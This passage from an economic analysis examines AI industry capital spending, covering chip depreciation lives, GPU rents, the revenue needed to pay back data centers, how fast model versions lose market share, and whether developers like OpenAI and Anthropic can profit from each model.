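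This complicates Jassy's claim to investors that revenue will grow faster than capital spending once the new data centers have been open for a few years, as it did in the early years of cloud computing. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting its cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, up from 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. With a constant k, the passing of time would not be enough to make revenue outgrow spending. That would start only when AWS was preparing for slower growth.

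Jassy also argued that a data center lasts more than 30 years and can house five or six generations of servers, so later generations don't need a new building. This reduces replacement spending, but replacement is the smaller part of total capital spending while a company is growing fast.

Revenue can grow faster than capital spending when a company expects growth to slow. Suppose the company in the top row correctly expects g to drop from 0.40 to 0.10 in a year's time. It immediately halves its spending, because it needs to put fewer new assets into service next year. Its suppliers would therefore notice the slowdown a year before its customers did. Capital intensity falls at once from 90% to 45%, then reaches 33% by the end of the year as revenue keeps growing at the old rate.

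Alternatively, k may fall, for example because chips get cheaper relative to the revenue they support. Spending then grows at g minus the rate at which k falls. If g is 0.40 and k falls at a rate of 0.15, spending grows at 0.25, so over a year revenue rises by 49% and spending by 28%. With k starting at 1, the company spends 58% of its revenue in the first year, 50% in the second and 43% in the third, while revenue keeps growing at the same rate. If k fell as fast as revenue grew, spending would not rise.

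When growth speeds up, capital spending rises faster than revenue. AWS's growth rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 36.7% two quarters later. With the table's values of k, d and T, that change would raise capital intensity from 51% to 70%. Such acceleration probably explains part of the 84% rise in capital spending that Fitzgerald found at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the year to the third quarter of 2026. An increase in k would have a similar effect, so the rise alone isn't enough to tell which of the two is responsible.

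### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the company forecasts its growth correctly. Suppose growth unexpectedly drops to 0.10, but the company in the top row keeps ordering for a g of 0.40. A year later, when everything it has ordered is in service, it has 35% more capacity than it needs. It could instead have stopped ordering for a full year from the day growth slowed. Its capital intensity would then have gone from 90% to zero and back up to about 33%, while its revenue kept growing.

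Amazon has some protection if demand falls short. It orders servers late, and Jassy said of them, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital." Most of its new AI capacity is also under contract for at least five years. These contracts protect Amazon only if the customers can pay, and one of them is a commitment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI. Spending on buildings is harder to stop because it starts two years ahead.

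Real spending is also uneven. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its forecast for the year implied $63–73 billion in the fourth. Capital intensity for a single quarter can jump if a few large deliveries arrive in September instead of October, so yearly figures are more reliable.

Capital spending can also rise because chips become more expensive. Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to about $220 billion because memory prices had risen, and the extra money buys no additional computing. Older equipment stays in the accounts at its original cost, so the k calculated from those accounts will understate the cost of the next expansion.

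Revenue that AI protects without increasing is the hardest to account for. Meta uses most of its data centers for its own apps and advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was $31.1 billion, nearly all of the $31.9 billion in cash that its operations generated, according to Fortune (2026). Revenue grew by 28%, but part of Meta's capital spending might have served only to avoid losing users and advertisers to competitors with better AI.

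Suppose Larkfield, when it still has one press and $1 million of sales, buys a second press to match a competitor's delivery times. Sales stay at $1 million, but would have dropped to $700,000 without the purchase. In the formula, k doubles from 0.5 to 1 and growth is zero, so the press looks like a waste of money. It may still have been a good purchase, but the accounts don't show that it prevented a $300,000 drop in sales.

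## How long chips last and how much revenue they must earn

A company's replacement spending depends mostly on how long its chips last. If chips were its only assets, k was 1 and growth had stopped, its capital intensity would be about 17% with chips that last six years and 33% with chips that last three. But a chip's lifespan can be defined in at least three ways.

### Physical, accounting and economic life

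Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of how often chips break. Meta ran 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would have been about 9%. The true rate was probably lower, because some faults need only a restart. Even at 9% a year, more than half the chips would still work after six years.

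The accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost. Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that this is the period for which the company itself expects to use the chip, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same hardware. A company that plans to sell early also subtracts the expected sale price from the cost it spreads. If a company buys a chip for $40,000 and expects to sell it for $16,000 after three years, it records $8,000 a year in depreciation. That is only about 20% more than the $6,700 a year recorded by a company that keeps the same chip for six years and expects it to be worth nothing at the end.

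A chip reaches the end of its economic life when it earns less than it costs to run. Electricity for an H100 costs about 13 cents an hour on Yuan and Long's figures, and renters were paying $2.74 an hour in October 2026. The rent would have to fall by about 95% before owners saved money by switching the chip off, or somewhat less if maintenance and staff are included.

Where power is scarce, a chip's economic life can end much sooner, because the chip uses electricity that a newer one could use. For an H100, the timing depends on the price of chips that didn't exist when its owner bought it. Suppose a site has enough power for either 100 H100s or 50 B300s. The H100s bring in $274 an hour, or about $260 after electricity. At the November price of $10.85 per chip per hour, the B300s would bring in $543. SemiAnalysis estimates that they cost $113 an hour to own and run, which leaves $430, so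 the owner should replace the H100s. But at $5.45, Sarı's median for recent chips, the B300s would leave only $160, and the owner should keep the H100s.

AI models lose value faster than either chip. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a leading model version's share of revenue on one marketplace halves within twelve weeks.

### The lives in company accounts

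Server lives of three or four years were once common. Most of the large buyers now use five or six:

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Most recent known change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | Down from 6 to 5 for some servers in 2025 |

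Meta lengthened the assumed life of its equipment by half a year in the same month that Amazon shortened its own. Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added about $1 to its earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs, which compiles company filings. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly for equipment it had decided to retire early. *AI Capex Arms Race*, an essay from early 2026, reports that Amazon expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by another $700 million.

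Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as still saying in October 2026 that servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and data centers seven to 40. With the third quarter's split of 65% to 35%, every $100 spent on technical infrastructure adds $11.70 to $15.80 to yearly depreciation, depending on the lives of the buildings and their equipment. If the servers lasted only three years, the range would be $22.50 to $26.70, so depreciation depends more on how long the servers last than on how long the buildings do.

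The main change in 2026 was Microsoft's decision, announced to investors in July, to depreciate its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15. The company expected little effect on profit but a larger one on reported capital expenditure, because it counts a lease as capital expenditure if the lease covers most of a building's life and so resembles a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it will now usually count as ordinary rent. Microsoft's reported capital intensity will therefore fall without any change in what it builds or rents.

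### The argument over depreciation

In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips. Spread over six years, they cost $16.7 billion a year, and over three years, $33.3 billion. If the company assumes six years but the chips last only three, it overstates its profit by $16.7 billion a year for three years, then has to write off the remaining $50 billion. Assuming a longer life postpones part of the cost without reducing the total.

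A growing company can keep postponing some of its depreciation by assuming that chips last longer. If purchases rise by 50% a year and reach $100 billion this year, depreciation is about $46 billion with six-year lives and $70 billion with three-year lives. If the company bought $100 billion every year instead, annual depreciation would eventually reach $100 billion under either assumption. Assuming lives that are too long therefore raises reported profits most while spending is growing fast, and the benefit disappears when growth stops.

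Cooper doubts that the companies are cheating. They have different plans for their equipment, and a company that assumes too long a life eventually has to explain a loss, as Amazon did. Cooper instead criticizes American accounting rules for not requiring companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $100 million data center consists of a $60 million structure that lasts 40 years and $40 million of cooling and power equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the parts separately produces an expense of $5.5 million a year at first. With the same honest estimates, treating the whole as one asset with the average life of 28 years lowers the annual expense to $3.6 million.

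The companies reply that they move old chips to lighter work, such as simple requests, and that customers still want all of them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough. A $40,000 chip that brings in $3,000 in its fifth year is worth running even if buying it was a poor investment.

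Such a mistake is slow to show up in the accounts. Under American rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from the equipment falls below the value in its books. The test counts later cash in full, though it is worth less than cash today. It also usually covers a group of assets, so cash from some chips can offset a shortfall on others.

### What the rents show

If chips lasted only three years, an H100 bought in early 2023 should have been nearly worthless by 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar forecast about Hopper, the H100's generation, while promoting its successor, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. He said that once Blackwell was shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away."

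Rents for Hopper chips rose after their successor, Blackwell, shipped. An H100 rented for $1.45–2.00 an hour in December 2025, and EconoTimes reported a rent of $2.74 in October 2026. Rents for the H100 and the later H200 were still rising at the end of November, according to another EconoTimes report. These are different measures, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but they all indicate that rents rose.

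At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, a large cloud company with costs of $1.17 an hour, SemiAnalysis' figure, breaks even if it rents out the chip 43% of the time. At $1.45, the bottom of the December range, it would have needed to rent it out 81% of the time, and a specialist AI cloud with higher costs might have lost money. Three years is therefore too short an estimate of the useful life of this generation of chips.

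A six-year life is harder to prove because the oldest H100s are only about four years old, and most of the industry's equipment is newer. The cost of Alphabet's property and equipment in service rose from $200 billion to $266 billion during 2025, according to filing data on edgar.tools, so at least about a quarter of it, by cost, had been in service for less than a year.

The rents also reflect a shortage of chips. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages and gluts can distort its prices. The earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a B300 produces about three times as many tokens an hour as an H100. On that rough basis, if anyone could rent a B300 at its cost of $2.26 an hour, an H100 would be worth only about 75 cents an hour.

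At that rent, Burry and the companies could both be partly right. Owners would keep renting out their H100s, since 75 cents is well above the cost of electricity, but they would no longer recover the $1.17 it costs to own and run them. Any business with high fixed costs and low running costs faces this danger, which the investor David Cahn illustrated with airlines. To justify a six-year life, an H100 bought in 2023 would have to cover its costs until 2029. That looks plausible if chips stay scarce, but optimistic otherwise.

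Even an accurate depreciation charge may be a poor guide to replacement spending. If a new chip costs twice as much as an old one and does three times the work, a company can replace its old capacity for two thirds of what it originally paid. But competitors can buy the new chips too, so replacing the old capacity may not be enough to keep up. Rajgopal points to Warren Buffett's broader definition of replacement spending, which counts whatever a company must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. For AI, that figure could be higher than depreciation.

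### The payback condition

For an investment in chips to pay, this has to hold on average over their lives:

**yearly revenue ≥ depreciation + operating cost + return on capital**

Operating cost includes electricity, staff and maintenance. The return on capital is what investors could have earned on another investment of similar risk. This example assumes $100 billion of chips, operating costs of $10 billion a year and a required return of 10%. The chips lose value steadily, so their average value is $50 billion.

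| | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Operating cost | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Return on capital | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Revenue needed each year | $31.7 billion | $48.3 billion |

Halving a chip's life raises the revenue needed by about 50%, rather than doubling it, because operating costs and the return don't change. The percentage increase is smaller for companies that spend more on operations.

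Jassy says Amazon's servers pay for themselves in a little under three years. Servers that last six years would then have about three more years to earn a return, while servers that last only three would earn back their cost and almost nothing more.

### Cahn's $600 billion question

Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, applied a simpler version of this test to the whole industry in a June 2024 essay, *AI's $600B Question*. Cahn expected Nvidia's data center revenue to reach an annual rate of $150 billion by the end of 2024. Chips made up about half the cost of owning and running a data center, so Cahn doubled that figure to include buildings, energy and other costs. Cahn then doubled it again because the businesses that bought the computing needed a 50% gross margin on their own sales.

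The same steps work with newer figures. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, report that Nvidia had data center revenue of $75.2 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in April 2026. At that rate, it would be $301 billion a year.

| | Cahn, 2024 | Rerun, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's yearly data center revenue | $150 billion | $301 billion |
| Doubled to include buildings, energy and other costs | $300 billion | $602 billion |
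| Doubled again for a 50% gross margin | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Cahn compared the $600 billion with generous guesses at the technology companies' AI revenue and found a gap of about $500 billion.

The calculation doesn't account for how long the chips last. The $600 billion makes more sense as the revenue that one year's chips must earn over their whole lives than as revenue the industry needs every year, which is how *AI Capex Arms Race* describes it. The $1.2 trillion for 2026 works out to $200 billion a year if the chips last six years and $400 billion a year if they last three. The industry would need the full amount every year only after buying chips at the same rate for as long as they last.

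The same essay divides AI revenue for 2026 by that year's AI capital expenditure, gets about 0.25, and concludes that the business is unsustainable. But this assumes that the chips must earn back their cost in 12 months. The essay's revenue forecast of $80–120 billion is also probably too low, since it was made before growth at the cloud companies accelerated.

The payback condition gives a better estimate. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital expenditure comes to about $765 billion in 2026. Suppose 65% goes on servers that last six years and 35% on buildings that last 25, with yearly operating costs of 10% of the investment and a required return of 10% on half of it. The data centers built with that money then need to bring in about $208 billion a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

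| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $208 billion |
| Operating costs are half as high | $170 billion |
| Investors require 15% instead of 10% | $227 billion |
| Servers last three years instead of six | $291 billion |
| Business customers need a 50% gross margin | $417 billion |

Cahn's second doubling matters most, and whether it applies depends on who buys the computing. It makes sense when a software company buys tokens and sells a product built on them, because that company needs its own margin. It doesn't apply when Meta uses its own chips to sell advertising, since no other business needs a margin. It also fits badly when a company like Larkfield uses AI to save staff time, because the benefit is lower costs rather than AI revenue.

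How long servers last matters more as the years pass. The $208 billion in revenue is required only for the assets bought in 2026, on top of what older data centers need. If the industry spent $765 billion every year, the requirement would grow to about $1.25 trillion after six years. Goldman Sachs expects spending to rise to about $1.6 trillion by 2031, so revenue would have to grow even faster. Comparing 2026 spending with 2026 revenue overstates the gap, though, because many of the chips won't start earning revenue until 2027.

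The consulting firm Bain used another method and got a larger number. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites Bain's estimate that AI will need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to break even, while the most aggressive forecast of adoption yields $1.2 trillion. Bain started from yearly capital spending of about $500 billion and assumed, based on the record of cloud companies, that a sustainable business spends about a quarter of its revenue on capital. If AI could prosper while spending 40% of its revenue on capital, the same spending would require only $1.25 trillion.

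## Why models have to be replaced so often

Training a model is an investment in the ordinary sense, because the developer pays for it before the model earns anything and then sells the result for months. But in their accounts, companies usually record training as research and development, an expense of the year it happens in, as Microsoft did with the cost of writing its programs.

Suppose a developer rents $1 billion of computing in 2025 to train a model that it sells in 2026. It reports a $1 billion expense in 2025, revenue with no training cost in 2026, and no capital expenditure in either year. The cloud company that owns the chips reports them as capital expenditure. A developer with its own chips would report capital expenditure on the chips, but not on the model.

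The missing amount can be very large. In a 2026 study for Epoch AI, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion. A little over half went on computing and most of the rest on staff. By comparison, Microsoft in fiscal 2000 and Adobe in fiscal 2018 each spent only about 20% of their revenue on research and capital expenditure combined.

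Adding a developer's research spending to the capital expenditure of the company it rents from, though, would count the same chips twice. Outsiders can't easily remove the overlap. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not disclose how much the company pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### How fast a version loses value

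A model's weights don't wear out, so a model loses value only because customers can get something better. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy tokens from nearly every major developer. They used archived copies of its public rankings to reconstruct weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers, where a version is a fixed set of weights with its own name and price.

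For each version, they multiplied the tokens sold each week by the list price and divided the result by the revenue of all paid versions. They then followed this revenue share for a year, starting four weeks after the version appeared so that customers had time to adopt it.

They used shares rather than dollars because economists measure depreciation by comparing what old and new assets earn at the same time. If a five-year-old taxi earns half as much as a new one, it has lost half its earning power, even if a shortage of taxis has doubled all fares. Similarly, a growing AI market raises the revenue of both old and new versions, and using shares removes that effect.

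The main results are for 62 frontier versions, which were among the most capable tenth of those on sale when they appeared. The typical one lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96% within a year. Other ways of measuring the yearly loss give 91–97%. As a continuous rate, like d in the capital-intensity formula, 96% a year is about 3.2. (A continuous rate can be above 1 because it applies to whatever is left at each moment.)

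Developers keep selling versions long after most of this value has gone. They typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after release, when it has 2.5% of its peak share, and shut it down 16 months after release. Spreading the training cost evenly over those 16 months would therefore understate expenses at the start. Expensing the whole cost at once may distort profit less than depreciating it over the three to five years that official statistics assume for software.

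### A falling share in a growing market

A version that loses 96% of its market share can lose much less of its revenue if the market is growing. A version with 10% of a $100 million market earns $10 million a year. If the market grows to $1.2 billion while the version's share drops to 0.8%, it still earns $9.6 million. Something like this happened on OpenRouter, where paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than at the start.

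But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. Over a year, OpenAI's total revenue grew about 3-fold and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold. If the market had grown at those rates, the typical version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

The marketplace also attracts customers who find it easy to leave, because a programmer there can switch models by changing one line of code. It doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model on their own work first. Nor does it include the developers' own chat apps, where versions probably lose users at least as fast because the developer usually changes the default model on the day of a release.

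A company's revenue can keep growing even when its models fall behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue still rose by about 45% in three months.

The rate also depends on what customers use the model for. In programming, which accounts for half the tokens that OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks, while in role-play it takes seven months. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline over the first year, partly because customers were still adopting the versions. A slightly better translation may not be worth the trouble of switching, whereas a coding agent that fails less often saves its user time every day.

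### Who takes the lost share

To find out where the customers go, Zhang and colleagues used as a benchmark the versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed price. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stayed constant, so any fall in their combined share had to come from stronger alternatives. They then attributed the fall to the products that had gained.

Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 10–14% of it, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with the same developer. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss, because developers rarely change the price of a version after release.

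These proportions are less certain than the overall decline because they come from only 28 versions. If the benchmark versions have to be at least a year old instead of 26 weeks, the part attributed to rivals drops to about half. The causes can also be hard to separate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Anthropic released a successor that February, the older model's share fell by three quarters in four weeks, but comparable rival models came out at the same time.

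Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for the speed of the decline:

**yearly rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × a**

Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own share of the market, and a is how much the best models improve in a year. Capability is a score based on many benchmark tests, in standard deviations. The estimate of θ is 2.74, so a version one standard deviation better than another has about 15 times its share, other things being equal. The best models improve by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version has 1.6% of the market. The formula gives a rate of 2.78, or a loss of 94% in a year. This rate is 8% above the 2.56 they measured for the same kind of loss without using θ or a.

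The formula also predicts how the decline differs between uses. Across the twelve types of use on OpenRouter, the measured rates averaged 96% of the predicted rates, although translation was a clear exception.

### What a developer keeps

A developer that replaces a version keeps its data, methods and computing systems, and it can build several versions on the same initial training run. Zhang and colleagues treat what carries over as a second asset. They estimate how fast it loses value from 47 releases that moved a developer up relative to the five leading developers. The average advantage fell from 0.51 standard deviations at first to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

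They estimate the loss at about 40–50% a year, far below the 96% for a single version. The statistical range is wide, though, from about 16% to 76% in the main test.

The share of a developer's spending that only replaces lost value depends on the balance between the two assets. If spending grows steadily at a rate g and the asset loses value at a rate d, the share that adds to the stock is g ÷ (g + d). For versions, d is 3.2, and Zhang and colleagues take g to be between 0.5 and 1.0. Only 14–24% of spending on versions therefore adds to the stock, and the other 76–86% replaces lost value.

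No developer reports how it divides its research between new versions and lasting capability. If OpenAI used all its research computing in 2025 for new versions, 19% of that computing was net investment. If it used half for new versions, the share was 36%. The corresponding estimates for Anthropic are 24% and 42%.

When a fast-growing company stops growing, most of its spending on chips disappears. With g at 0.40 and d at 0.20, that spending falls by two thirds, ignoring the lag. Spending on versions falls by only a quarter when g drops from 1.0 to zero. Replacing models therefore looks like a structural cost, not just a cost of growth.

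But the 3.2 depends on how fast rivals improve, so it would fall if the whole industry slowed down. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a typical leading developer would lose about 87% of its share in a year if it alone stopped releasing models. If all developers of proprietary models stopped, each would lose about 41%, because customers would move to models that anyone can download. The second estimate depends on downloadable models continuing to improve at the current pace, which is doubtful if they rely on ideas from the leading companies.

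### What one version has to earn

A version that loses value this quickly has to pay for itself soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues express its lifetime revenue, with later revenue discounted at 10% a year, as a multiple, M, of its yearly revenue rate four weeks after launch. If M is 0.53, the version earns over its lifetime what it would earn in about six months at that early rate.

Suppose a version costs $500 million to train and its gross margin is 60%. It needs lifetime revenue of $833 million to cover the training. Dividing that by 0.53 gives a required early rate of about $1.6 billion a year. The result depends heavily on how fast the market grows:

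| Market growth in a year | M, in years | Yearly revenue rate needed four weeks after launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $2.1 billion |
| 2.7 times | 0.53 | $1.6 billion |
| 4.5 times | 0.65 | $1.3 billion |
| 12.5 times | 1.20 | $0.7 billion |

A gross margin of 30% would double each of the required rates.

The last row uses OpenRouter's growth and is probably too high. When Zhang and colleagues divided developers' reported revenue among their model versions, based on each version's share on OpenRouter, the median version earned the equivalent of only 0.41 years of revenue at its early rate, which is close to the row with no growth.

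Even so, many versions seem to earn back the cost of their final training run, the long computation that produces the weights a developer sells. For ten versions with estimates of that cost, lifetime gross profit at a 60% margin ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost, with a median of 2.6. The median is only a rough guide because most of the cost estimates are low-confidence.

The final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers also pay for experiments, including failed ones, and for earlier models they learned from. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the versions they released that year. A version that earned 2.6 times the cost of its final run would therefore cover at most about a quarter of its share of all research compute. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because some of that compute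 will also help later versions, but a version can clearly earn more than its final run cost without paying for the research behind it.

### Can each model be profitable while the company loses money?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI developers have a good business despite their losses. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he gave an example with deliberately simplified numbers. A company trains a model for $1 billion. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, but the company spends $10 billion training its successor.

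| | The current model over its life | The company this year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Inference | –$1 billion | –$1 billion |
| Training | –$1 billion | –$10 billion |
| Result | $2 billion | –$7 billion |

Amodei said, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." He had made a similar argument in a 2025 conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Dubach quotes that version in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In it, a model that costs $100 million brings in $200 million while the company trains a successor that costs $1 billion.

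The arithmetic is sound, and it works the same way as Larkfield's loss of cash in the year it bought a press. In the 2026 example, the current model brings in $3 billion more than it costs to run, so the company makes a profit if the next model costs less than $3 billion to train. If training costs levelled off at $10 billion and each model kept the same proportions, the company would earn $20 billion a year.

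Amodei also described how the industry might look at that point. A developer might spend $100 billion a year on computing, half for research and half for inference, and the inference half might support $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. More generally, if computing is the only cost, a developer makes a profit when the share of its computing budget spent on research is smaller than its gross margin. In this example, the research share is 50% and the gross margin is 67%.

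Developers have to buy computing before they know how much demand there will be, so yearly profit is a poor guide to the health of the business. If demand in the example reached only $75 billion, inference would need $25 billion of computing, the rest would go to research, and the company would lose $25 billion. If demand were higher than expected, more of the computing would go to inference and less to research, and profit would rise. A profitable year may mean that the developer bought too little computing.

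Patel objected that a developer can't treat the next model as optional. Without it, he said, the company would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. The OpenRouter data support his main point, though not the exact timing. Training the successor is partly a cost of keeping the revenue the company already has, so leaving that cost out makes the business look more profitable than it is.

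Amodei replied that high costs of entry would limit the industry to three or four companies, as in cloud computing, and that their models differ enough to keep margins above zero. He also expects the cost of each new model to stop rising so fast, because computing can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows much more slowly. Both points are plausible, and they imply that a model's gross profit could eventually exceed the cost of its replacement, but companies would still have to keep replacing their models.

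### The test case of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. They published their study in January 2026 and revised it in March, after new information raised their estimate of inference costs. OpenAI's costs are known only for the company as a whole, so they counted all its products during the 127 days when GPT-5 and its close relative GPT-5.1 were its main models, from August to December 2025. They estimated the following:

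| August to December 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference, for paying and free users | –4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff, excluding research | –1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | –0.5 |
| Offices, legal and administration | –0.2 |
| **Result before research and development** | **–0.1** |

The gross margin was about 30%, with a likely range of 25–45%. After other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, not counting research or the roughly 20% of revenue it gave Microsoft under a separate agreement.

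Sevilla and colleagues counted OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months before GPT-5's launch, about $5 billion, as the model's development cost. Gross profit covered only about a third of that. By this test, GPT-5 lost money over its life, unlike the model in Amodei's example.

The four-month period is the most debatable choice, because OpenAI began some of the relevant work much earlier and some of the work done in those months will help later models. Including GPT-5.2 and its first three months raises gross profit to about $4 billion, but it also raises development costs to more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even.

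How free users are counted also makes a big difference. They accounted for 40–50% of inference costs, and OpenAI might reasonably regard serving them as advertising. Excluding that cost, gross profit during GPT-5's time as the main model would be about $3.5–4 billion, and the gross margin around 60%. The gross profit would still be less than the $5 billion of development costs, but not by much.

Zhang and colleagues get a similar result for the whole of 2025 by counting the value each company's models lost as a cost. If half of research computing went into particular model versions and half into lasting capability, OpenAI fell $1.8 billion short after paying for inference, and Anthropic fell $0.8 billion short. Excluding OpenAI's free users turns its shortfall into a $1.7 billion surplus. None of these results includes staff costs.

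Amodei's example differs from the 2025 estimates largely because it assumes a higher gross margin. Amodei assumed 75%, while Sevilla and colleagues estimate about 30% for OpenAI and report that Anthropic projected about 40%. At 40%, the model in the example would make $0.6 billion instead of $2 billion. OpenAI also used nearly half its computing for research in 2025, so it was far from meeting the condition that the research share be smaller than the gross margin.

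These are results for one year in a fast-growing industry. Amodei said in February that Anthropic could become profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and Mowshowitz reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

### Replacing a model and maintaining a program

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under the industry code for prepackaged software. Software companies also have to keep spending on their products, but those products last longer. Zhang and colleagues compare their estimates with the rates that American official statistics use:

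| Asset | Value lost in a year |
|---|---|
| Model version | 96% |
| Capability a developer carries into later models | about 40–50% |
| Prepackaged software | 55% |
| Software a company writes or orders for itself | 33% |
| Research and development at software publishers | 22% |

The comparison is approximate because the two official software rates are based on assumptions about how long software lasts, and the research rate is based on economists' estimates. It suggests that a developer's accumulated capability ages about as fast as ordinary software, while each version of a model ages much faster.

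Part of the reason is that a software company can improve the product its customers already have. When Larkfield fixes a fault in its layout program, it changes a few lines of code and keeps the rest. Its customers also have books saved in the program's format and know where the buttons are, so most will stay even if a competitor releases a slightly better program. A programmer who buys tokens through OpenRouter has much less reason to stay.

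The cost of training a model, like the cost of writing a program, does not depend on how many customers use it. If Larkfield had to rewrite its $400,000 program three times a year, it would spend $1.2 million annually. That is 120% of revenue when sales are $1 million, but only 12% when they are $10 million. The cost of replacing models could therefore become a small part of revenue as sales grow, even if models are still replaced often. Chips are different, because ten times as many answers require roughly ten times as many chips.

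That would require revenue to grow faster than training budgets. Amodei expects it to, because each additional dollar of research improves a model less than the last, so a developer already spending $50 billion a year on training gains little from another $20 billion. Patel pointed out that the gain is larger if a competitor is spending the money. Developers have to beat their rivals rather than reach a fixed standard, so they may all spend more on training as their revenue grows, just to keep their positions.

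## Whether falling costs let each dollar of capital earn more

In the growth formula, revenue can outgrow capital spending if k, the capital needed per dollar of revenue, keeps falling. The inverse of k is the yearly revenue that each dollar of capital earns:

**revenue per dollar of capital = price per token × tokens per unit of compute × compute per dollar**

A unit of compute here is the work one standard chip, such as an H100, can do in an hour. A newer chip that works three times as fast provides three units an hour. The second factor counts only tokens the company sells, so idle chips lower it.

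Suppose a company pays $50,000 for an H100 and its share of the server and building. The company sells 20 million tokens an hour, for all 8,760 hours of the year, at 25 cents per million. That brings in $43,800 a year, or 88 cents per dollar of capital. If the price then halves and better software doubles the chip's output, each dollar still earns 88 cents. It earns more only if output rises by a larger factor than the price falls.

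### Compute per dollar

SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs about 1.9 times as much per hour to own and run as an H100. It produces roughly three times as many tokens from the same model, so a dollar buys about 55% more tokens. The two chips are about three years apart, so the improvement is roughly 16% a year.

Higher memory prices have offset some of the fall in costs. They added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, so each dollar bought about 9% less than the company had expected. The effect on AI equipment alone was probably larger, because Amazon's total includes spending outside its data centers.

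### Tokens per unit of compute

Models and software have improved much faster than chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens models used on science, mathematics and programming tests to calculate the cost of reaching a given score. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year.

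Cheaper chips and stronger competition caused some of that fall. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies can sell answers from the same one, and its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that efficiency improved about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.2, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

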